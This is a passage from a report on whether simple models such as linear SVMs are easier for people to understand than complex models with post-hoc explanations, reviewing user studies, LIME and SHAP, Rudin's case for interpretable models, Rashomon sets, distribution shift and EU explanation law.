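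Their experiments show that this isn't enough. One version classified artificial images of shapes accurately, but its coefficients picked out the relevant shapes hardly better than chance. Its network had computed the answer early on and then spread it over the pixels in a meaningless way. Versions with a more suitable structure highlighted the shapes much better and were about as accurate.

The definition allows this because it doesn't limit how complicated it can be to calculate the coefficients. Different coefficients can also give the same prediction. For example, the formula for "exactly one of two inputs is on" can be written as (1 − 2x₂)x₁ + x₂ or as x₁ + (1 − 2x₁)x₂. When both inputs are on, x₁ contributes −1 and x₂ contributes 1 in the first version, and these contributions are swapped in the second. Both versions are exact and readable by the definition, but they differ in which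 input counts against the answer.

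## Experiments on whether people understand simple models better

A person can understand a model well enough for one purpose but not for another. A doctor using the four-feature linear SVM for pneumonia may be able to simulate the model, for example by working out that it will give a certain patient a score of 0.9. She may also be able to notice when a score is badly wrong, or to treat patients better with the model than without it. In experiments, simple models have made simulation easier but have helped much less with catching errors or making decisions. People who call simple models easier to understand often assume that these abilities go together.

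None of these studies tested an SVM, but several tested linear models that calculate their answers in the same way as a linear SVM.

### Working out a model's answer by hand

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested the usual ranking of models by interpretability on 1,000 people recruited online. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The models gave yes or no answers on made-up data with two to five features. The data were simple enough for every model to classify perfectly, so no model had an advantage in accuracy.

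Participants first worked out a model's answer for one input. The researchers then changed one feature slightly and asked for the new answer, without giving participants space to redo the calculation. Half of the correct answers were "yes", and the change flipped the answer half of the time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on either question. The table covers the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had made a full effort.

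| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Trees were clearly the easiest. Logistic regression beat the network on the changed input, but its lead of four percentage points on the original input wasn't statistically significant.

The worksheets probably explain why that lead was so small. For logistic regression, participants filled in a box for each multiplication, added up the results, and put the total into a formula. The network's worksheet repeated this layout for every unit. People could get the right answer from either model by following the instructions, without understanding what the model was doing. The main difference was that the network's worksheet took longer to complete, sometimes more than 30 minutes.

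Asking what happens when an input changes is a better test of understanding. In one example, a network outputs "no" when its two inputs are a = −85 and b = −17, and the participant has to say what happens if a falls to −89. With logistic regression, one multiplication gives the change in the weighted sum. In this network, the change raises one hidden unit from 206.54 to 216.22 and another from 16.42 to 17.26, while a third stays at zero. All three units in the next layer also stay at zero, so the output is still "no". A person has to follow the change through both layers to be sure of this.

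The percentages are lower after allowing for guesses. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random, about 55% of people knew the answer for the changed input with the tree, 25% with logistic regression and 7% with the network. This supports the claim that linear models are easier to simulate than networks. But it also means most people couldn't predict how a small change to the input would affect the output of a linear model with at most five features.

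Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed to run each model. People took longer on models with more operations, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which the researchers take as a sign that people may struggle with more than about 100 operations. The researchers didn't test other kinds of model of that size, so the difficulty could come from the number of operations or from something particular to networks.

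### Trees, tables and weighted sums

Other experiments compared different ways of writing down a simple model. Huysmans and colleagues, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), tested decision tables, decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. They measured people's accuracy, speed and confidence in answering questions about each. Decision tables did best on all three measures.

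The oblique rules were the closest thing to an SVM in these experiments, because a linear SVM amounts to a single oblique rule. An ordinary rule tests one feature at a time (for example, "age is over 65"), while an oblique rule tests a weighted sum of features.

*The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness of Expert* compares four ways of presenting knowledge in DEX, a program for building decision-support systems: tables of rules, decision trees, three-dimensional graphs and lists of regression weights. People rated trees the clearest. The two studies got different results for tables and trees, possibly because they used different tasks and displays, but a weighted sum did not do best in either. The results from Slack and colleagues fit this pattern. Linear models may be easier to follow than neural networks, but they are probably not the easiest simple models.

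A model's size isn't a reliable guide to how well people understand it either. Slack and colleagues describe six experiments in which Lage and colleagues had a total of 900 people use sets of if-then rules. People took longer to use more complex rule sets but weren't significantly less accurate. *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, which reports a survey of 69 people, also criticizes researchers for judging a tree's comprehensibility only by its size.

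### Showing people the weights of a linear model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested simulation, error correction and decisions with the same model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model. Its simplest version was:

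price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

An apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet therefore gets a prediction of $1,015,000.

In the first experiment, the researchers divided 1,250 people into five groups. Two groups saw a model's weights and two saw only its predictions. Within each pair, one group had the two-feature model above and the other had an eight-feature model with the same weights for bathrooms and area. The fifth group had no model. The two models' rounded predictions were identical for all but one apartment, so differences between the groups had to come mainly from how the models were displayed. The "black box" in this study was a linear model with hidden weights rather than a complex model.

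People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. The paper's test statistic implies a large advantage, about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups that had a model. But people who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were the worst, even compared with those who saw no weights.

Being better at simulating the model didn't make people follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, the group with the visible two-feature model and the group with the hidden eight-feature model strayed from the predictions by almost the same amount (a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations), although the first group said they were slightly more confident in the model. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by accepting its predictions. Having any model improved people's estimates by about 1.1 standard deviations,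 but seeing its weights didn't improve them further.

The researchers also tested whether people would notice when the model went wrong, using an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model overprices it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

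A second experiment, with 750 people, used prices one-tenth as large in case New York prices had confused participants. The results were similar, but the harm from seeing the weights was somewhat larger, at about 0.3 standard deviations.

Results were less consistent for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000 when the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. Seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people's estimates were from the prediction, although the researchers also report that it made those estimates worse.

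### Why visible weights hid the mistake

The third experiment suggested an explanation. This time 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and changes the guess to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. There was again no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. But seeing the weights no longer made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment for themselves.

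Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why seeing the model's weights had made people worse at correcting it. The numbers on the screen might have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout, or people who had just simulated the model well might have stuck to the high price they had worked out. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the simulation step. Seeing the weights still made people worse at correcting the model, by about 0.35 standard deviations, so sticking to a simulated price can't be the whole explanation.

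Some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more than those who saw no warning, and whether they could see the model's weights made no significant difference.

The weights did help the researchers, who saw from them how much the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments around that. They say this design work would have been harder with a black-box model. Weights can therefore help someone who studies a linear model to find its weak points, though they may not help someone who looks at one case after another.

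The eight-feature model also had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, to compensate for the correlation with the number of bedrooms. The researchers suggest that this may have confused people or made them distrust the model. As with the superconductor model earlier in the report, a weight can look wrong to a reader even when it is correct within the formula.

### Simple and complex models in schools and housing

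Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues always used a linear model. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, compared simple models with a random forest, a complex model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education models predicted whether a student would fail, and the housing models predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000.

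Each person saw one simple model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one random forest. Some forests came with SHAP, which uses Shapley values to show how much each feature contributed to one prediction. Participants predicted each model's output for one student or house and named the feature they thought mattered most to the model overall.

The simple models and the forests did not differ significantly on either task. People also rated the simple models as more confusing in both education and housing. Bell and colleagues conclude that black-box models may be as explainable to users as interpretable ones.

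The individual models differed a lot, which the averages don't show. On the housing data, people predicted the tree's output significantly better than that of the linear regression or the forest without SHAP. On the education data, no model differed significantly from the tree. But the tree was poor for the second task, finding the most important feature. With the linear regression for housing, 71 of 84 people (85%) named house grade, as did 75 of 88 (85%) with the forest and SHAP. With the tree, people split between several features, and no answer got more than 30 of 76 votes, so at most 39% were right. Many chose the feature at the top of the tree, although the instructions gave each feature's importance.

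The design also favoured the forests by showing everyone a ranking of the features by overall importance, even in the condition without SHAP. Nobody had to use an unexplained black box, and people could complete the second task by reading the ranking. The results therefore suggest that a formula or a tree diagram added little to a list of important features. A comparison without that list might have favoured the simple models.

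A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't show that two models are equally clear. Each person answered only one question of each type per model, which makes the scores noisy. Some people misread the second task and named the feature that mattered most for the particular student or house they were shown.

### Over-trust among data scientists

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who build models for a living. The researchers trained two models to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000: a readable generalized additive model and a more complex model made of many decision trees. They explained the additive model with charts of each feature's curve and the complex one with SHAP charts. The two models were almost equally accurate.

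The researchers watched 11 data scientists use one of the two sets of charts. They had planted problems in the data. For example, they had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so the charts showed a spike in predicted income at 38. Only 4 of the 11 found this suspicious. One participant using the additive model noted the spike, didn't know the reason for it, and decided that it made sense. Only one person noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category under different names. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

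The additive model had a clearer advantage in a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience. People who saw its charts answered factual questions about them more accurately than people who saw SHAP charts, and they reported less mental effort. For some participants, the researchers scrambled the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This made people less confident in the model, and those shown the additive model's charts became more sceptical than those shown SHAP charts.

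But the scrambled charts did not significantly change how ready for use people thought the model was. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated its readiness highly, and few mentioned suspicions. Only 5.6% could accurately explain what the scores in the chart for a single prediction meant. Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. This is encouraging, but it is only a correlation from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance. Both the charts and the models differed in the study's comparison, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from the additive model itself. Still, a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the data scientists' mistakes, since a clear chart can make a faulty model look reasonable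 even to experts who are trying to find its faults.

### Small models, paid volunteers and short tasks

The networks in Slack and colleagues' experiment had only three units in each hidden layer, so the results probably understate how much easier linear models are to simulate than the networks people use in practice. But the linear models were also tiny, and in the Poursabzi-Sangdeh experiments, showing people all the weights could do harm even with only eight features. None of these experiments tested a model nearly as large as a linear SVM with 50,000 word counts, so they aren't evidence that such a model is easy to understand.

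Online participants may also have had little reason to try hard. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid them a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, regardless of accuracy. Low effort could have reduced the benefits of seeing the weights, but it doesn't easily explain why seeing them made participants worse at correcting errors, since participants who couldn't see them got the same fee. It is also a less convincing explanation for the results from the data scientists that Kaur and colleagues watched in person.

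A more serious limitation is that the tasks were short. Participants in Bell and colleagues' study spent about ten minutes on the survey, while a loan officer might use the same five weights every day for years. There is slight evidence that people can learn a short formula with practice. In a small pilot study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature model's weights for earlier apartments gave first estimates closer to its predictions than the other groups did. They had apparently learned the rule and begun to use it themselves, which would be valuable when the model is more accurate than its users.

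Most of these studies test real people on simplified tasks, which is the middle of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation, and success on such tasks may not carry over to real work. Bell and colleagues cite a field study in which explanations made people more confident but had a negligible effect on the quality of their decisions.

### People as judges of explanations

People are also poor judges of whether an explanation is correct. Many of the data scientists accepted charts with scrambled labels, so a high rating shows only that an explanation is convincing. Scores from simulation tasks are better evidence than ratings of clarity or trust, because they compare people's answers with the model's actual output.

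A good simulation score doesn't show that an explanation matches the model's calculation, because an approximation can also help people predict the output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected more than 2,100 responses from people who tried to predict a model's output with and without explanations. On data in tables, LIME, which approximates a complex model near one input with a linear one, helped them predict both the original output and the effect of changing the input.

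The weights of a linear model describe its calculation exactly, but people in the apartment experiments were worse at catching the model's mistakes when they could see the weights. Researchers therefore have to test an explanation's fidelity and usefulness separately. They can test fidelity by comparing the explanation with the model, but they need human participants to test usefulness.

### What can be inferred about SVMs

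A linear SVM with a few features should give nearly the same simulation results as the logistic regression in Slack and colleagues' experiment, since both start from the same kind of weighted sum. People using the logistic regression worksheet then had to turn the total into a probability and check whether it was above 0.5. A linear SVM only requires the equivalent check that the total is positive, so it might be slightly easier, although its weights would be different.

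The results on error correction probably also apply to linear SVMs, because a linear SVM can overvalue a feature just as the apartment model overvalued bathrooms. This inference is less certain, because the apartment model predicted a price, which people can compare with their own estimate. A raw SVM score of 0.9 has no familiar scale, so people may find it harder to tell when the score is too high.

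Kernel SVMs are much less like the models in these experiments. To calculate the output of one with a Gaussian kernel, five features and 20 support vectors, a person has to do five subtractions for each support vector, square the results, add them up, calculate an exponential, multiply it by alpha and add the result to the total. This takes more than 300 steps, compared with about ten for a linear SVM on the same features. The step counts aren't exactly comparable with those of Slack and colleagues, but a kernel SVM this size probably takes too many steps for most people to work through by hand.

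A kernel SVM could still do well on other tasks. A doctor might predict its output by looking at the most similar past patients, or catch an error by noticing that none of them resembles the new one. Testing this would require showing some people the support vectors and comparing their answers with those of people who see a linear SVM's weights or a network with a post-hoc explanation.

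## Using a simple model or explaining a complex one

A bank that has to explain its lending decisions can use a model people can follow directly, such as a linear SVM with a few features, or it can use a more complex model and apply a post-hoc explanation method to each decision. LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used explanation methods, both describe a complex model's decision with a small linear model. Which option is better depends on how reliable the explanations are and how much less accurate the simple model is.

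### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It only needs to run the model, so it works in the same way on a linear SVM, a kernel SVM or a neural network. To explain how a model classified an email, LIME does the following:

1. Describe the email by which words it contains, even if the model itself uses less readable features.
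2. Make variations of the email by deleting random words.
3. Run the model on every variation.
4. Give each variation a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original email and σ is a width that the analyst chooses. Closer variations count for more.
5. Choose at most K words, and fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from whether those words are present.

The weights in this linear model are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

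The two-unit network from earlier in the report is small enough to do this by hand. Its output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose both are on, so the output is 0. Switching off either input changes the output to 1, and switching off both changes it back to 0. Let D² be the number of inputs switched off, and let each of the four combinations appear equally often. By symmetry, both inputs get the same weight:

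| Width σ | Weight on each input |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.96 |
| 1 | −0.46 |
| 5 | −0.02 |

With a narrow width, each input appears to count heavily against an output of 1, while with a wide one neither input appears to matter much, even though the network and its input are the same in every row. No weighted sum can express the network's actual rule.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the variations and showing the user the result. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the linear model introduces sources of uncertainty, which people tend to overlook.

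LIME can still find serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a Gaussian-kernel SVM that classified newsgroup posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The SVM correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. It comes from the header of a post and has nothing to do with religion, so the SVM would probably do much worse on text from other sources. A linear SVM trained on the same words would probably have given "Posting" a large weight, which an analyst could have found by sorting the words by weight.

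### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which splits a model's output into one score per feature:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

Here φ₀ is the model's average output, m is the number of features and the other terms are Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of scores has all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with the others. LIME's usual settings can violate the first and third properties, but they show that the same kind of regression produces Shapley values if one removes the penalty on complexity and weights the variations in a particular way.

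For a linear model with independent features, this gives the simple rule mentioned earlier in the report:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

The invented linear SVM for pneumonia gave a patient a score of 0.9. Suppose the average patient is 50 years old, takes 18 breaths a minute, and has a urea level of 6 and a blood pressure of 125. The average score is then −1.0.

| Feature | Patient | Average | Weight | SHAP score |
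|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 70 | 50 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Breaths per minute | 24 | 18 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Blood urea | 8 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Blood pressure | 110 | 125 | −0.02 | 0.3 |

The four scores add up to 1.9, which takes the total from −1.0 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models sets φ₀ to the constant b, which is −3 here, but the scores add up correctly only if φ₀ is the average output.

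Anyone with the weights and the averages can work out this table with a calculator, so SHAP adds little to a small linear SVM. The scores also depend on which patients the averages come from. In a hospital where the average patient is 70, this patient's age would get a score of 0, even though the patient and the model are the same.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof makes the scores unique only after someone has chosen a value function, which defines the model's output when only some of the features are known. For the two-unit network with both inputs on, two value functions give different scores, and both sets of scores have all three properties. If an unknown input is equally likely to be on or off, the average output is 0.5 and each input gets a score of −0.25. If an unknown input counts as off, the starting output is 0 and both scores are 0, because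 each input adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second.

### Weighted sums as explanations

LIME and SHAP both rely on the assumption that people can understand a short weighted sum, so they depend on the claim that this report examines. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues are more cautious, saying that no user can be expected to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is visible. LIME therefore limits the number of words in its explanations.

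Evidence against the interpretability of linear models therefore also counts against these methods. In the apartment experiments, people missed a linear model's mistakes when they could see its weights, so they may also miss a neural network's mistakes when they see a LIME explanation. Like the weights of a linear SVM, both methods can also give importance to suppressor variables.

The weighted sum in a small linear SVM is the model itself, not an approximation of it. But in a linear SVM with 50,000 word counts, the sum is too long to read, and an analyst may end up using LIME or SHAP to pick out a few words. At that size, using a simple model and relying on a post-hoc explanation are not fully separate options.

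### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known case against explaining complex models. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to understand.

Rudin's first premise is that post-hoc explanations cannot match a model perfectly. An explanation that did would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

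The 90% example is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who can run both models can see whether they agree on a given case. Whether they agree for the same reasons is much harder to tell. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin thinks that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation could therefore predict the tool's output well and still be wrong about how the tool works.

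The premise also doesn't cover every post-hoc explanation. Suppose someone changes one feature of a loan application, runs a neural network again and gets a different decision. The statement that this change reverses the decision is exactly true, though it describes almost nothing else about the network. A sufficient reason that a computer has proved is also exactly true. Rudin instead objects that the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person, and that knowing it doesn't help a judge combine the model's output with facts that weren't in the model's input, such as the seriousness of the current crime.

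An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same. They show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

Her second premise is that simple models often match complex ones when the data are structured and the features meaningful, as in a table of ages, incomes and test results. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did, and the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features. She argues that interpretability increases accuracy in such projects.

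She also compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data on people in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The person has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise they predict no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but its error rates on the Broward County data were similar to theirs. The long questionnaire also makes mistakes more likely. If 1% of answers contain a typing error, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers have at least one.

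This comparison is good evidence that 130 factors can be unnecessary, but we can learn little from it about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests the model would be interpretable if the company published it. So she is comparing a secret model with a public one. The case for publishing models is strong, but it applies as much to a secret linear SVM as to a secret network.

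Rudin concludes from these premises that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She has not come across a high-stakes application that needs a black box, but accepts that there could be one. She also admits that interpretable models can take more computing time and expertise to build.

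The conclusion follows fairly easily when the two models are equally accurate, because the only drawback is the extra work. When the complex model is more accurate, someone has to weigh the difference. Lipton warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people who give up predictive power should make sure their reasons for wanting transparency are good, and not just an institution's bias against new methods. In medicine, a transparent model may win doctors' trust now but get in the way of better care later. His warning is compatible with Rudin's weaker rule, since nobody can judge whether giving up accuracy is worthwhile without knowing how much would be lost.

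Not every SVM would count as simple by Rudin's standard. One of her examples is a scoring system for predicting arrests that has five yes/no features, each worth 1 or −1 points. A linear SVM with a handful of features comes close, but one with 50,000 features doesn't, and neither does a typical kernel SVM.

### Many equally good models

Rudin's second premise is about what usually happens, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) offer a theory of why in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. The statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon" for cases in which many different models describe the same data about equally well. He took it from the 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

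The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose error on the training data is close to the lowest possible:

error of f ≤ error of the best model + θ

If the best model misclassifies 10% of the examples and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misclassifies at most 11%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in the class that belong to the set.

The more good models there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is simple. Suppose 1% of the models in a large class are good, and the class contains 500 simple models scattered through it at random. The chance that all 500 are bad is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. The analyst therefore knows before searching that a good simple model almost certainly exists.

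Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample of complex ones. They prove a more realistic version, which assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it and that small changes to a model cause only small changes in its error. Another of their theorems covers performance on new data, but it assumes that the models that are good on new data include a simple one, which nobody can check directly. As an indirect check, they suggest comparing many different algorithms on the same problem. If the algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for an interpretable model is more likely to succeed.

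They also measured the ratio on 52 data sets while making the models more complex, for example by using deeper decision trees. In every case, the lowest training error fell at first and then levelled off, while the share of good models shrank. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found a similar decline in the ratio on 19 data sets, and argues that analysts who suspect noise in their data can expect simpler models to do well. That argument would apply to many of the problems Rudin cares about, since nobody can predict arrests or illness very precisely from a few recorded facts.

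*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) recommends searching the Rashomon set, the models that predict about equally well, for ones that are also fair or that fit the conventions of a field. But having many such models to choose from weakens the claim that a simple model reveals why something happens, because another model may predict equally well from different features, as with the additive models earlier in the report.

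Sometimes the set contains no simple models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) collected every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best, which allows a typical error about 7% larger than the best model's. For California house prices, all 16 models in the set used boosting, which combines many small trees that correct one another's errors. For wine ratings, the set had 27 models, of which 11 used boosting and 16 were ensembles of trees. Both datasets are tables with meaningful features, the kind of data on which Rudin expects simple models to compete.

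### How much accuracy simple models lose

Many surveys include a curve that shows accuracy rising as interpretability falls. Rudin objects to an early version from DARPA, the US military's research agency, because it wasn't plotted from data. Mumuni and Mumuni include a similar chart in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models* (2025), but add that it applies to complex problems and that simple models are competitive on simpler ones. Their view is therefore closer to Rudin's than the chart alone suggests.

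A 2026 comparison by Billa et al. gives better evidence about tabular data. It covered 16 combinations of interpretable method and task on 216 real data sets. The models had to predict a number in 137 of these and choose between two classes in 79.

The explainable boosting machine ranked first for accuracy in predicting numbers. It is a generalized additive model that learns its curves by boosting and can include interactions between features. A method that searches for a short mathematical formula was close behind, and their scores did not differ significantly in a direct comparison. Linear models ranked near the bottom, so the simplest models were less accurate than even other interpretable ones. They did worst where the relationships in the data were far from linear.

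For classification, the main use of SVMs, the methods could hardly be ranked. The explainable boosting machine had a slight lead, naive Bayes (a simple method based on probabilities) did badly, and the rest, including logistic regression and decision trees, had overlapping results. Billa et al. could not predict from a data set's properties which method would do best, so they advise analysts to try several. Finding the smallest accurate decision trees took up to about 100 times as long as training ordinary ones, which supports Rudin's point about the extra work.

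The comparison did not include SVMs, large ensembles of trees or ordinary neural networks, so it can't measure the gap between simple and complex models. Its results do make it plausible that a linear SVM would perform nearly as well as other interpretable classifiers on many tabular datasets.

For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning is much more accurate, but she thinks researchers can build some interpretability into the networks without losing this advantage. For text, the advantage of neural networks depends more on the task. An SVM can sort posts by topic from the words they contain, although the 94% accuracy in the LIME example was partly due to the headers. But nobody has a linear SVM that can summarize a contract or write a program. For tasks like these, people have to choose between a neural network with imperfect explanations and no automatic system.

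### When conditions change

Accuracy comparisons usually test models on data from the same source as the training data, but a hospital that buys a model from elsewhere has different patients and equipment. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear model can do better than a complex one in the new setting, even if it did worse in the original tests.

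In their main example, the correct prediction is a straight-line part plus a curved part. The straight-line part is the same in both hospitals. Suppose that the curve has the same shape in the new hospital, but only k times its original strength. A flexible model that has learned the full curve is now wrong by 1 − k times the curve. A linear model ignores the curve, so it is wrong by k times the curve. If the average square of the original curve is 1, their average squared errors, apart from unavoidable noise, are:

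flexible model: (1 − k)²

linear model: k²

If k is 0.8, the flexible model's error is 0.04 and the linear model's is 0.64, so the flexible model is far better. If k is 0.3, the errors are 0.49 and 0.09, and the linear model is better. The errors are equal when k is 0.5. With limited data, flexible models usually also make larger errors in estimating the curve. Under some further assumptions, an extra error of 0.2 from this source would make the two models equal at a k of 0.6 instead.

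Lin and colleagues caution that if the curve is a stable fact about the disease, leaving it out only makes the predictions worse, and that if the straight-line part changes between hospitals, the linear model fails too. The proof covers numerical predictions, not classifications, so it applies to a linear SVM only by analogy. A kernel SVM would count as a flexible model in this comparison. Lin and colleagues also cite a review of clinical studies in which machine learning did not consistently outperform logistic regression.

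They advise testing models on whole hospitals, regions or years that were not in the training data. This matters for Rudin's rule about equal performance, because two models can be equally accurate on a random sample of old cases but perform very differently in a new hospital.

### Misleading cues in brain recordings

A recent experiment seems to show the same advantage in practice. Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, used recordings from people who imagined moving their left or right hand, as shown by an arrow on a screen. A classifier could therefore identify the hand from the brain's response to the arrow instead of the imagined movement. Such a classifier would be useless to someone who wants to control a wheelchair and sees no arrow.

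The researchers trained two deep networks and a standard method on recordings that began either when the arrow appeared or half a second later. The standard method combines the electrode signals into a few new ones, measures the average strength of each, and classifies the results with linear discriminant analysis. This last step is a linear classifier of the same form as a linear SVM. All the models in the table were trained on other people's recordings and tested on a new person.

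| Model | Effect of including the arrow, first data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConvNet | +12.6 points | +5.4 points |
| REVE | +8.9 points | +5.3 points |
| Standard method | −3.2 points | −3.3 points |

The networks' higher accuracy was misleading. On the first data set, attribution maps showed that the networks relied mostly on the first half second and on electrodes towards the back of the head. Without the arrow, they relied more on areas that control movement.

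The standard method's resistance comes from how it processes the signal, not from its linear classifier. Trocellier and colleagues explain that it averages the signal's strength over the whole recording, so it can't pick out a brief response. It also filtered out the slow waves in which such responses mostly appear, while the networks received them. An earlier study they cite used a linear model on features that kept the timing, and it told left arrows from right ones with almost 89% accuracy. A linear SVM with those features could probably use the brain's response to the arrows too.

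The simple method was also less accurate at the real task. In one test without the arrow, DeepConvNet was right 75.1% of the time on the first data set, even with three electrodes removed from its input. The simple method used all the electrodes and was right 60.6% of the time on new people and 67.9% when it trained on the same person.

So the experiment supports choosing features carefully more than using a linear classifier. It also shows a use for post-hoc explanations that Rudin tends to undervalue. The attribution maps didn't have to describe the networks perfectly to show that something was wrong, and the researchers could then test their suspicion by removing the arrow, whereas a judge who relies on an explanation of one person's risk score usually can't run a test like that.

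### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

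Both articles were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. When Article 13 starts to bind lenders depends on that amendment.

Neither article requires a particular kind of model. A bank can use a neural network if its staff can interpret the output and the bank can explain its decisions. A linear SVM doesn't automatically comply, since a printout of 50,000 weights would not help a loan officer interpret a score.

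The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also gives people rights over fully automated decisions. Rudin complained that it calls for an explanation rather than an interpretable model, and that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate. The EU's Court of Justice partly settled this in February 2025, in the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. By that standard, a model's decisions still need to be explained even if anyone can inspect its formula.

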